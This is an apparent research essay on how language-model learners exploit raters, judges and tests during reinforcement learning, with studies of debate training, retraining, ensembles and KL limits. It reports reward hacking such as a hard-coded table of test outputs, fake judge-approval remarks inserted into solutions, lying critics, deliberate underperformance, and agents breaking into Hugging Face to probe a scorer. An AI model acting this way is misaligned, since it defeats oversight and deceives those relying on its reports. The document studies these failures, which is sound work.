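A developer with no gold standard for a task can still monitor tests of other abilities. In DeepSeek's example, programming got worse while the reward rose, so a programming test would have revealed the problem. In Gnani's run, programming improved by 13 points while translation collapsed, so a developer who monitored only programming would have thought the run was a success. This kind of monitoring works only if one of the tests covers the ability being damaged, and nobody knows in advance which ability that will be.

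Another option is to find the stopping point on a smaller learner, for which a stronger model can serve as the gold standard, and stop the large learner at the same point. Gao and colleagues' results support this, since their two learners peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but Raychev and colleagues' results do not. With one of their raters, stopping the larger learner at the step where the smaller one peaked would have trained it for about 190 steps too many. Matching KL divergence instead of steps might work better, but neither experiment used models anywhere near the frontier.

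People can also compare saved versions of the learner. Scoring every answer by hand would take far too long, but checking a sample takes much less time. Detecting that people prefer the newer of two versions 45% of the time instead of 50% takes about 780 comparisons, with an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten minutes each, that is 130 hours of work. Detecting a drop to 48% would take about 4,900 comparisons, or around 820 hours.

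A large company can afford this for a few checkpoints in each run, so the stopping problem is easier to solve than it first appears, at least for tasks where people can recognise good work. It remains unsolved where the learner's mistakes are too subtle for checkers to notice, which is more likely when answers are longer or more technical.

### Fixed checks are exploitable too

If raters are unreliable, a developer might prefer to train only on verifiable rewards, and many developers have moved in that direction. In a review of 2025, Karpathy called training on such rewards the "de facto new major stage" in building language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, he attributed the rapid progress of coding models partly to tests that either pass or fail, and said that writing is much harder to judge (quoted in Willison, 2026).

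A precise rule can still reward the wrong thing, although the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes rule-based checks as resistant to exploitation. Gnani's judge could not see the learner's private reasoning, so the team used a separate rule to control the reasoning's length. The first version gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning. Average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score for the answers rose. A milder rule that rewarded a target length cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered scores on AIME problems by more than 25 points. The team then penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

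Software tests have a similar weakness, because they cover only some of what a program should do. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows, and the hidden tests included queries that did both.

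All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs to their expected outputs. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

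Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. The table of test inputs is clearly exploitation, but an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to make them work together leaves the same kind of gap. Such integration failures may also explain why stronger models, which are better at building large programs, had smaller gaps. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, since the agents revised their programs in response to test results while their parameters stayed the same. A learner rewarded for passing the visible tests would receive full reward for both kinds of failure, so training could make either more common.

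### Whether "impractical" is the right word

A much smarter rater is unavailable for the most capable model, so the requirement is impossible to meet, not just impractical. For other models it is often practical, since a developer can use an existing model as the rater and pay a few times more per training step. These facts alone don't show that training against a rater is impractical at the frontier, because that conclusion also depends on premise 4, the claim that a rater no smarter than its learner will fail.

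Developers do not always act as if that claim were true. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward model of R1's own size, and trained V4 with V4 itself as the judge. But a company's use of a method shows only that the resulting model was good enough to release. Some exploitation may have gone unnoticed, since Gnani's team found the damage to translation because they had a test for it.

The main effect of lacking a reliable rater seems to be that DeepSeek chose to do less training. It ran R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards but used preference rewards for only 400 steps of R1's training. Some of that difference may be because a model probably needs less practice to become pleasant to talk to than to become good at mathematics. But *DeepSeek-R1* describes longer reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, as an unsolved problem.

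## Adding a critic: debate training with a weaker judge

When no smarter rater exists, a developer can use the learner's ability to help the current rater. In debate training, the learner writes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a weaker judge reads both before ruling. The critic is usually the learner with different instructions, so it becomes more capable as the learner does. The judge only has to decide whether the mistake the critic describes is real, rather than find mistakes without help.

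Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in 2018 and supported it with a theoretical argument. A judge who can check only simple claims could settle much harder questions by watching two perfect debaters, because the debaters would narrow their disagreement to a claim simple enough for the judge to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this argument shows only that a winning strategy exists for the correct answer, not that training will find it.

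A critic helps only if it lowers the acceptance of wrong answers more than that of correct ones. In the small example of selection, the rater accepted 99% of the flawed type of answer and 80% of correct answers. If a critic cuts the acceptance of flawed answers to 70% and leaves correct ones at 80%, the flawed type becomes less common relative to correct answers in every round. But if the critic also makes unfair attacks that cut the acceptance of correct answers to 65%, the flawed type overtakes them after 46 rounds.

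### One debate, step by step

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The experimenters had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. A debate went as follows:

1. The learner reasons privately, then writes a solution that the others can read.
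2. The same model, now prompted as the critic, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. If a share r of the votes favours the solution, the solution earns r and the critique earns 1 − r.

The critic gains only what the solver loses, apart from small penalties for exceeding the word limit. About half of each batch trains the model to solve problems, and the rest trains it to criticise solutions. To train the critic, the software fixes one solution and samples several critiques of it, so that differences in reward come from the critiques.

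After training, the developer uses only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

### Training against the judge alone

The baseline used the same learner and judge without a critic. The judge's score kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The learner began to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the run and in almost all after 60%. The judge's written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

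In one late example, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The learner counted the ways of leaving some of letters 1 to 7 in the pile, which gave 2⁷, or 128, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others. The correct total is 704. The learner also included invented remarks in its solution, in which the critic found no flaws and the judge followed the argument easily. The real judge accepted the solution.

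Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to help the judge without a second player, and both did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose between two solutions. The learner exploited this judge faster, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness. In the other, the learner had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

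### What the critic changed

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 0.726 | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 0.747 | 4 |
| Known answers | 0.773 | 1 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers:

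(0.747 − 0.726) / (0.773 − 0.726) ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is imprecise because debate raised peak accuracy by only two points. If the errors in the published estimates are roughly normal, the share recovered could be between about 15% and 75%. The true range is wider because the estimates treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because it makes the decision of when to stop training less critical. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained solutions. Exploitation may have been slower partly because the learner was changing more slowly. A judge-only run at the lower rate would help separate this effect from the effect of debate.

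In one debate run, the critic worked as intended on a problem that asked for the minimum value of an expression in three positive numbers. The learner answered about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the size of the answer did not reveal the mistake. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that the learner's value required a cubic equation to have three positive roots, when it had only one real root. This gave the judge, which had the full solution, one specific claim to check, and it ruled against the solution.

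### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test whether debate can compensate for a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the learner exploited the weakened judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and the decline slowed further when the solver could reply to the critique before the judge ruled.

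With this rebuttal, the learner nearly matched the accuracy it reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, apparently because one critique was already enough. An extra round therefore seems to help most when the judge is least capable on its own.

The solutions improved even though the arguments in these debates were often poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and wrote in capital letters. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started out less accurate than the ordinary judge with one critique, but its accuracy declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how well the learner keeps its gains may depend more on this rate than on the judge's starting accuracy.

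### When the critic exploits the judge

Without a word limit, debate failed. The critiques grew much longer, the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to write a solution that withstands any attack. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation by the critic unless developers restrict the players.

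The word limit reduced this problem but didn't remove it. One version of the prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but it got no reward when the judge agreed, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic limited to 150 words was more aggressive than one limited to 100 and occasionally dominated the debate. However, some real mistakes take more than 100 words to explain.

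Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which exploitation got worse under debate. In that experiment, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was trained on easier competition problems, with its reasoning limited to 768 tokens. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second.

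The solver's accuracy still rose in that experiment. Only score differences within a group matter, so training continues to favour correct work as long as the judge scores it slightly higher on average than incorrect work. The judge can therefore become much less accurate without immediately harming the learner, although a developer would have less margin if the critic improved further. The easier problems may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, but the word limits probably matter too, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge when there were no such limits.

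Lechner and colleagues show that a judge's errors can cause a much larger number of mistakes by the learner, where a mistake is a wrong answer proposed in a series of debates. For any number d above 1, they construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels except for k corrupted ones, mistakes grow only about in proportion to k. With d = 20, a judge that errs in 1% of debates might leave a learner wrong closer to 20% of the time, depending on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. These are worst cases on specially constructed problems, so they don't predict what will happen on mathematics or coding.

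Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewarding the critic for the truth instead of for winning would fix it. They used the known answers, which would not be available in practice. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The learner could evidently recognise more mistakes than it could get the judge to accept, so the judge's ability still limits what debate can achieve.

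It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, which suggests that the solver and critic must train together. But they also cite an experiment that used best-of-n sampling instead of training, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. That experiment covered only ten coding problems, and best-of-n sampling cannot produce new behaviour the way a long training run can.

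### Which judges benefit from a critique

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges without training any models. A stronger model answered coding problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family then judged the answer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added math problems.

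The table shows the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Critic / judge | Judge sees only the answer | Judge also sees one critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5, 122 billion / 35 billion | 0.661 | 0.846 |
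| Code | gpt-oss, 120 billion / 20 billion | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5, 35 billion / Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5, 122 billion / 35 billion | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss, 120 billion / 20 billion | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5, 35 billion / Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare debate with a judge that has also read the answering model's defence of its answer. With the gpt-oss models on mathematics, reading that defence lowered the judge's score to 0.682, and debate raised it back to 0.746, about the same as when the judge saw only the answer. This comparison still matters for training, because a learner can include a persuasive defence in its answer, as the DeepMind baseline did. In every case where a critique helped,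 further rebuttals added almost nothing.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. This ability seems to be different from skill at the task. Gemini 3 Flash benefited greatly from debate on logic puzzles even though it could solve only 12.5% of them itself, while the smaller gpt-oss model could solve 59% of the coding problems and did not benefit. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a judge can use a critique on problems it usually can't solve.

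Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When they reviewed correct verdicts in debates, judges in the successful pairings had checked the answer at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 16% to 31% of cases with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% without one. The analysis covers only five pairings, and the two conditions failed together, so it cannot show which matters more.

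Two coding examples from Elasky and colleagues show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The program checked only that this number was at least n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The critic gave the example of three nodes and a sum of three, where the minimum is five. Without the critique, the judge had accepted the program. With it, the judge worked through the example and rejected the program. In the other, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n = 0. The judge accepted the program anyway, claiming that it handled this case separately, although it contained no such code.

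Even a successful judge may rely too much on the critic. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is largely adopting the critic's view. That works well when the critic is untrained and usually right, but training would reward a critic for exploiting that reliance.

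People may use debates differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of two-answer questions about science and technology. Human judges improved from 41% to 58% correct. They started below chance partly because the experiment deliberately included many people who held a false belief about the topic. Results for weaker models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Although the people gained more, they finished only a little above chance and were still less accurate than both models.

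### Learners that hold back

Debate gives both players a reason to do their best, but a learner might already tend to do less than it can. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Reinforcement learning overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs. Solving the problem correctly was apparently an easier way to earn reward than deceiving the judge.

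Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that such behaviour can be more persistent. They made small models underperform on selected topics, then used debate-style training to restore their performance. Weaker judges slowed the recovery in one experiment, and longer debates slowed it in another. In the second experiment, the judge usually penalised the poor answers, but what the models learned on other topics no longer carried over to the selected ones.

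An extra round can therefore help prevent exploitation but make it harder to correct a learner that holds back. The evidence for the second effect comes from question-answering tasks, and Brown and colleagues did not test realistic countermeasures. Debate also relies on the critic trying to win. If both players already shared the aim of misleading the judge, they could cooperate, and the critic would offer no protection.

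### A hypothesis about any fixed rater

Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to prevent it. In every set-up they tried, a single model trained directly against an LLM judge learned to exploit the judge. But they used only one judge model, at two levels of ability, so their claim about far more intelligent judges goes well beyond their data. KataGo's defeats by weaker opponents and the learner that fooled GPT-4.1 fit the hypothesis better than the view that a rater only needs to be smarter than the learner.

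If the hypothesis is right, a smarter frozen rater would only delay exploitation. In debate, a rater weaker than its learner can last longer because it gets help from a critic that improves during training. But the rater, or judge, is still frozen, and both the solver and the critic gain by finding its flaws, which is why the DeepMind runs needed a word limit.

### What competition mathematics can show

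The DeepMind runs show that debate can reduce exploitation in competition mathematics when the learner has become better at the task than the judge. This result may not extend to research proposals or advice, where a judge could find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

Mathematics may be an unfavourable test for debate in one respect, because the judge has to rule on the final answer and a learner can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In pilot debates by Elasky and colleagues, models often did this even on recent olympiad problems that they were unlikely to have seen. A critic may then find a real mistake without showing that the answer is wrong, and the judge has to solve the problem itself to check the answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the steps of a solution against a rubric, so that a valid criticism would count directly towards the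 grade.

For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge as the gold standard. This would show whether debate helps, as measured by the stronger judge, but that judge may share the smaller one's weaknesses, as it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The effects of exploitation may also spread between tasks. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the learner's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If a developer mixes open-ended tasks with mathematics, a few exploitable tasks could therefore affect the learner's behaviour on many others.

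## Retraining, combining and limiting raters

In the debate runs at Google DeepMind, a critic helped the judge, but the judge stayed fixed throughout. A developer without a much smarter rater can also retrain the rater during the run, combine several raters, limit how far training moves the learner, or use copies of the current model to help people judge the next one.

### Retraining on the learner's current answers

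As training changes the learner, its answers become less like those the rater learned from, and the rater's scores become less reliable. Researchers call this staleness. The usual remedy is to periodically have people compare some of the learner's current answers, then retrain the rater on those comparisons.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this. The learner had 410 million parameters and the raters had 70 or 160 million, so the learner was up to about six times the rater's size. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, compared pairs of the learner's answers to 1,000 prompts. The learner then trained against the new rater for 6,000 steps.

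Over-optimisation shrank and the gold-standard score rose with each round. Most designs gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' untested formula for retraining in stages also predicts diminishing gains.

The largest improvement came from training each new rater on the comparisons from all rounds so far, instead of only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the learner from the original model each round was reliable but threw away what it had learned. A learner that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

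A small rater can therefore hold up quite well against a larger learner if it keeps getting correct labels for the learner's latest answers. But the labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because they came from the gold standard. If a learner can fool the people who label its answers, their wrong labels would corrupt the new rater as well as the old one.

### A judge that supplies its own labels

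For the most capable models, the cheapest source of new labels is the judge itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) shows what can happen when the judge is used this way. The study used image generators containing a language model that can also judge whether an image matches its prompt. The reward was how strongly this judge answered "Yes".

With a frozen copy of the judge, the reward rose while the images got worse. The generator lost 7.6 points out of 100 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for. Chen and Pan also compared the judge's scores for the generator's current images with those of a panel of three separate image raters, and the rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Over the same period, the judge's AUC on a fixed set of good and bad images stayed at 0.812 because neither the judge nor the images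 had changed, so a developer who checked only static accuracy would have missed the problem.

The experimenters then refreshed the judge every 2,000 steps by retraining it on the generator's current images, with the judge's own verdicts as labels, and freezing it again. Each refresh temporarily raised its agreement with the panel, but the median peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. These figures come from only three runs, but the reason for the decline seems clear, since retraining gave the judge new images without any new information about which ones were good.

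Letting the judge change continuously was worse. When it shared its trainable parameters with the generator, its AUC on the fixed images fell to 0.630 and the generator lost 9.4 points on GenEval. DeepSeek-V4 also uses one network to answer and to judge. The result may not apply there, because DeepSeek trains that network to judge, whereas this judge changed only as a side effect of training the generator. DeepSeek still has good reason to measure whether training makes its judge less accurate.

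A small amount of outside evidence helped far more than self-labelling. The generator scored 49.5 on GenEval before training and 44.9 after training against a judge that the experimenters had locked after 250 steps. When the panel replaced this judge on one image in 16, the generator reached 54.4. The best version reached 60.2 with about the same number of panel scores. It used a second copy of the judge that kept changing with the generator. When the two copies diverged, the panel scored the images that the changing copy had come to overrate most. The locked judge also scored partly blurred versions of each image, which accounts for much of the gain. A generator trained with a separate 7-billion-parameter judge scoring every image reached 56.0.

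### Sending selected cases to people

VeriFine, a training system from the chip company NVIDIA, gets its outside evidence from people. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter driving model that takes in camera images, explains the scene and proposes an action. A 2-billion-parameter rater learned to answer five yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether the action is safe and whether the explanation matches the visible scene. It learned from labels that Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5 produced using a written rubric.

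The cycle works as follows:

1. The learner trains against the current rater on driving scenes that the rater's scores helped to select.
2. Every 150 steps, a fixed evaluator compares the learner's explanations with human-checked ones for 2,134 scenes. If progress stalls, or the rater's score and the evaluator's score move apart, the system calls for help.
3. It selects responses on which the rater's verdict seems uncertain, inconsistent or especially important, and people score them.
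4. A software agent revises the rubric to fit the human scores. People settle the remaining disagreements, and sometimes change their own scores after seeing the agent's reasons.
5. Claude Opus 5 labels new examples with the revised rubric, and a new small rater learns from them.

People scored 433 ordinary cases for the first rater and 179 difficult ones for the second. The first rater's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on ordinary test cases but only 0.07 on difficult ones, where the second rater reached 0.74. The drop to 0.07 overstates how outdated the first rater had become overall, because the system had picked the difficult cases partly for disagreements between the rater and people. On all the test cases, the third rater reached 0.82. The people who scored those cases had not seen any rater's scores, so this agreement does not come from the agent persuading them.

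The fixed evaluator also scored the learner overall, from 0 to 100, on separate test scenes. The table's third column shows results with scenes chosen at random, where only the rater differs between rows.

| Rater | Learner's score, selected scenes | Learner's score, random scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| First | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| Second | 70.6 | 65.3 |
| Third | 71.6 | 68.5 |

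With random scenes, the learner got slightly worse when trained against the first rater and improved by 8 points when trained against the third. This is good evidence that revising the rater helped, even with a learner four times the rater's size.

The experiment is less reassuring about training the most capable models, because Claude Opus 5 taught the rater and a developer training such a model has no more capable teacher to use. The fixed evaluator also learned from scores that frontier models gave using the same kind of rubric, so it may miss the same things as the rater. Zhou and colleagues restarted the learner from the same model in every round, so no learner had to keep improving against successive raters.

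### Does retraining run short of information?

In each round of the driving experiment, the learner received 512 rewards per step for 2,700 steps, or about 1.4 million rewards in total. People had scored 612 cases to calibrate the rater. This imbalance underlies a more general argument against relying on retraining.

A learner can collect as many rewards as the developer has the computing power to produce, and each one changes the learner even if the reward is wrong. But the rater's information about what people want must ultimately come from people. A developer can train the rater against the learner, so that both search equally hard for the rater's errors, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a learner speeds up a program only for the input sizes in the test. Some users would call that cheating and others would be happy with it, and no amount of computation can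 determine which view the rater should apply.

The same problem separates this contest from generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one network produces fake photographs and another learns to tell them from a supply of real ones. A rater has no supply of certified good answers to hard tasks, so rater and learner could settle on answers that satisfy the rater but leave out part of what the user asked for.

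The argument is right about unlimited optimisation, but it doesn't establish how soon the shortage begins to matter. A human label can accomplish much more than a reward, because a rater built from a language model has already learned a great deal about what people want. The 612 driving cases were needed mostly to correct how the rater applied a rubric to unusual scenes, not to teach it what a pedestrian is.

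Current training systems also fail because they lack information that developers already have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Developers don't need new preference data to know that breaking into another company is unacceptable, and an ordinary LLM judge would probably have recognised the break-in from a record of the agents' actions. Checking for such behaviour can help developers a lot before they reach any limit on what people can tell a rater.

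### Combining several raters

An ensemble is a group of raters whose scores the developer combines into one reward. The developer hopes that an answer that fools one rater will not fool the others. The simplest method is to average the scores, but the developer can also use the lowest score or subtract a penalty that grows with the raters' disagreement. In the invented example below, the penalty is the variance of the three scores.

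| Answer | Three raters' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trick that fools two raters | 1.00, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Trick that fools all three | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The average score is higher for both tricks than for honest work. The other two methods reject the trick that fools two raters, but no method that uses only these scores can reject the trick that fools all three.

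*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these methods on small reward models, using Gao and colleagues' set-up. An ensemble almost always did better than a single rater. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented over-optimisation completely, while averaging the scores still failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

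The extra computing needed to combine several reward models is manageable. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one model with three output layers, so that the three raters shared nearly all their parameters, and reached about the same gold-standard score as with three separate models.

The harder problem is that raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that each rater's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The error in the average of k raters then has variance

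σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If ρ is 0.5, three raters reduce the variance by a third and ten reduce it by 45%, but no number of raters can reduce it by more than half. Averaging removes only the errors that the raters do not share, and training can then lead the learner to exploit the shared ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training, but learners still found answers that all the members overrated. Zhou's judges from different model families likewise accepted many of the same wrong answers. Raters from different rounds of retraining may also add variety, but when Wolf and colleagues combined theirs, some over-optimisation remained after four rounds.

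The image experiment gives a more recent example, in which optimising harder against the panel of three raters raised the panel's score more but improved the generator less. When the raters supplied the whole reward, their average score rose by 1.39 standard deviations and the generator gained 2 points on GenEval. When they scored only one image in 16, their average score rose by 0.12 standard deviations and the generator gained 4.9 points.

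Shared errors may not be the whole explanation, because the panel rated how much people generally like an image as well as how well it matches the prompt. Chen and Pan asked the single 7-billion-parameter judge directly about the match, and it led to a gain of 6.5 points. A single rater that measures the intended quality can evidently be more useful than three that partly measure something else.

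### What it costs to limit the learner

If the rater cannot improve, the developer can make the learner rely on it less, with a KL penalty or by stopping early. A KL penalty grows as the learner moves away from the starting model, whether the change is good or bad. If a type of answer makes up a share p of the starting model's output, a learner that switches to giving only that type moves by ln(1/p) nats. For a sound but unusual method of proof that appears in one answer in a thousand, that is 6.9 nats, and it is the same for an equally rare trick that the rater wrongly rewards. A limit of 5 nats would rule out full adoption of either. If the trick appears in only one answer in a million, switching to it entirely is a move of 13.8 nats, and a limit of 10 would let the learner fully adopt the method but not the trick. A KL limit therefore protects best when the rater's worst errors lie further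 from the starting model than the skills the developer wants to teach.

In the image experiment, the exploited images typically fell within the range that covers 95% of the starting model's ordinary output, as measured by that model's own likelihoods. They were varied, coherent pictures that got the prompt wrong, such as a van instead of a truck. Chen and Pan trained with seven strengths of a penalty similar to KL. With weak penalties, the generator learned but the panel's score ended well below its starting level. Strong penalties stopped this decline by stopping the generator from learning. No strength gave both a good gain in reward and a stable panel score. The judge in these runs shared parameters with the generator, so part of the damage came from changes in the judge. A penalty might work better with a frozen judge.

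For language models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Stopping early is simpler if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The check in VeriFine is meant to detect that peak, but it depends on more than two thousand scenes with human-checked explanations. Without such a set, a cautious developer has to stop before the likely peak and give up whatever the model would have learned in the remaining steps.

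A disagreement penalty is more selective, because it lets the learner move a long way wherever the raters agree. But an excellent answer of a new kind could receive scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.40, the same as the trick in the table, and the penalty would then rank it below ordinary honest work. The penalty is a milder form of refusing whatever the rater cannot follow, and it has the same drawback at the frontier.

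### Copies that help the overseer

Retraining, ensembles and penalties all still require someone to recognise good work. Christiano's iterated amplification tries to make that person, whom he calls the overseer, more capable as the learner improves.

The overseer starts with a weak model and a question that is too hard for either of them alone. She divides the question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. She and the copies form a team that is slow but more capable than one copy. The developer then trains a new model to give the team's answers directly, or to earn a high score from the team. Copies of the new model help the overseer with the next round. If she divides each question into ten parts and training loses none of the team's ability, then after four rounds one call to the newest model does the work of 10,000 calls to the original.

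In this scheme the rater is the team and the learner is one new model. The team can remain more capable than the learner, even though no smarter model exists, because it uses far more computation on each question.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to judging. Their example is an agent that learns to write a fantasy novel. A person can't read a whole novel for every reward, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each job is narrower than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers with ordinary reward models. The finished agents then help people evaluate work on harder tasks.

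Both plans assume that a hard judgement can be split into easier ones. This is plausible for checking a novel's grammar, but less so for judging whether the novel is good or whether a new idea in mathematics is promising. A flaw can also lie in how the parts fit together, as in the *SpecBench* programs whose features worked separately but failed when combined.

Errors may also build up from round to round. If each copy answers its part correctly 99% of the time and the team needs all ten parts to be right, the team is right 90% of the time. If the new model is only as reliable as that team, the next team, made of its copies, is right only 37% of the time. The overseer can slow this decline by asking for the same part in several ways and comparing the answers, but copies of one model share nearly all their errors.

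The evidence on single steps of recursive reward modelling is modest. Leike's team used one helper, a bug-finding model, which brought no clear improvement. Chains of overseers did poorly across a large capability gap in most of the games that Engels and colleagues modelled, but those estimates came from prompted models, so they are weak evidence about chains in which developers train each model to help.

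Both plans repeat an unproven step. A person helped by the current model must judge the next model reliably, even after training has selected that model's answers for their effect on this same team. More computing power does not guarantee reliable judgement. The new model may know something the team would not think to look for, as when the picture-drawing learner has memorised the painting it copies. If the team misses such an error, the model that learns it will then help judge its successor.
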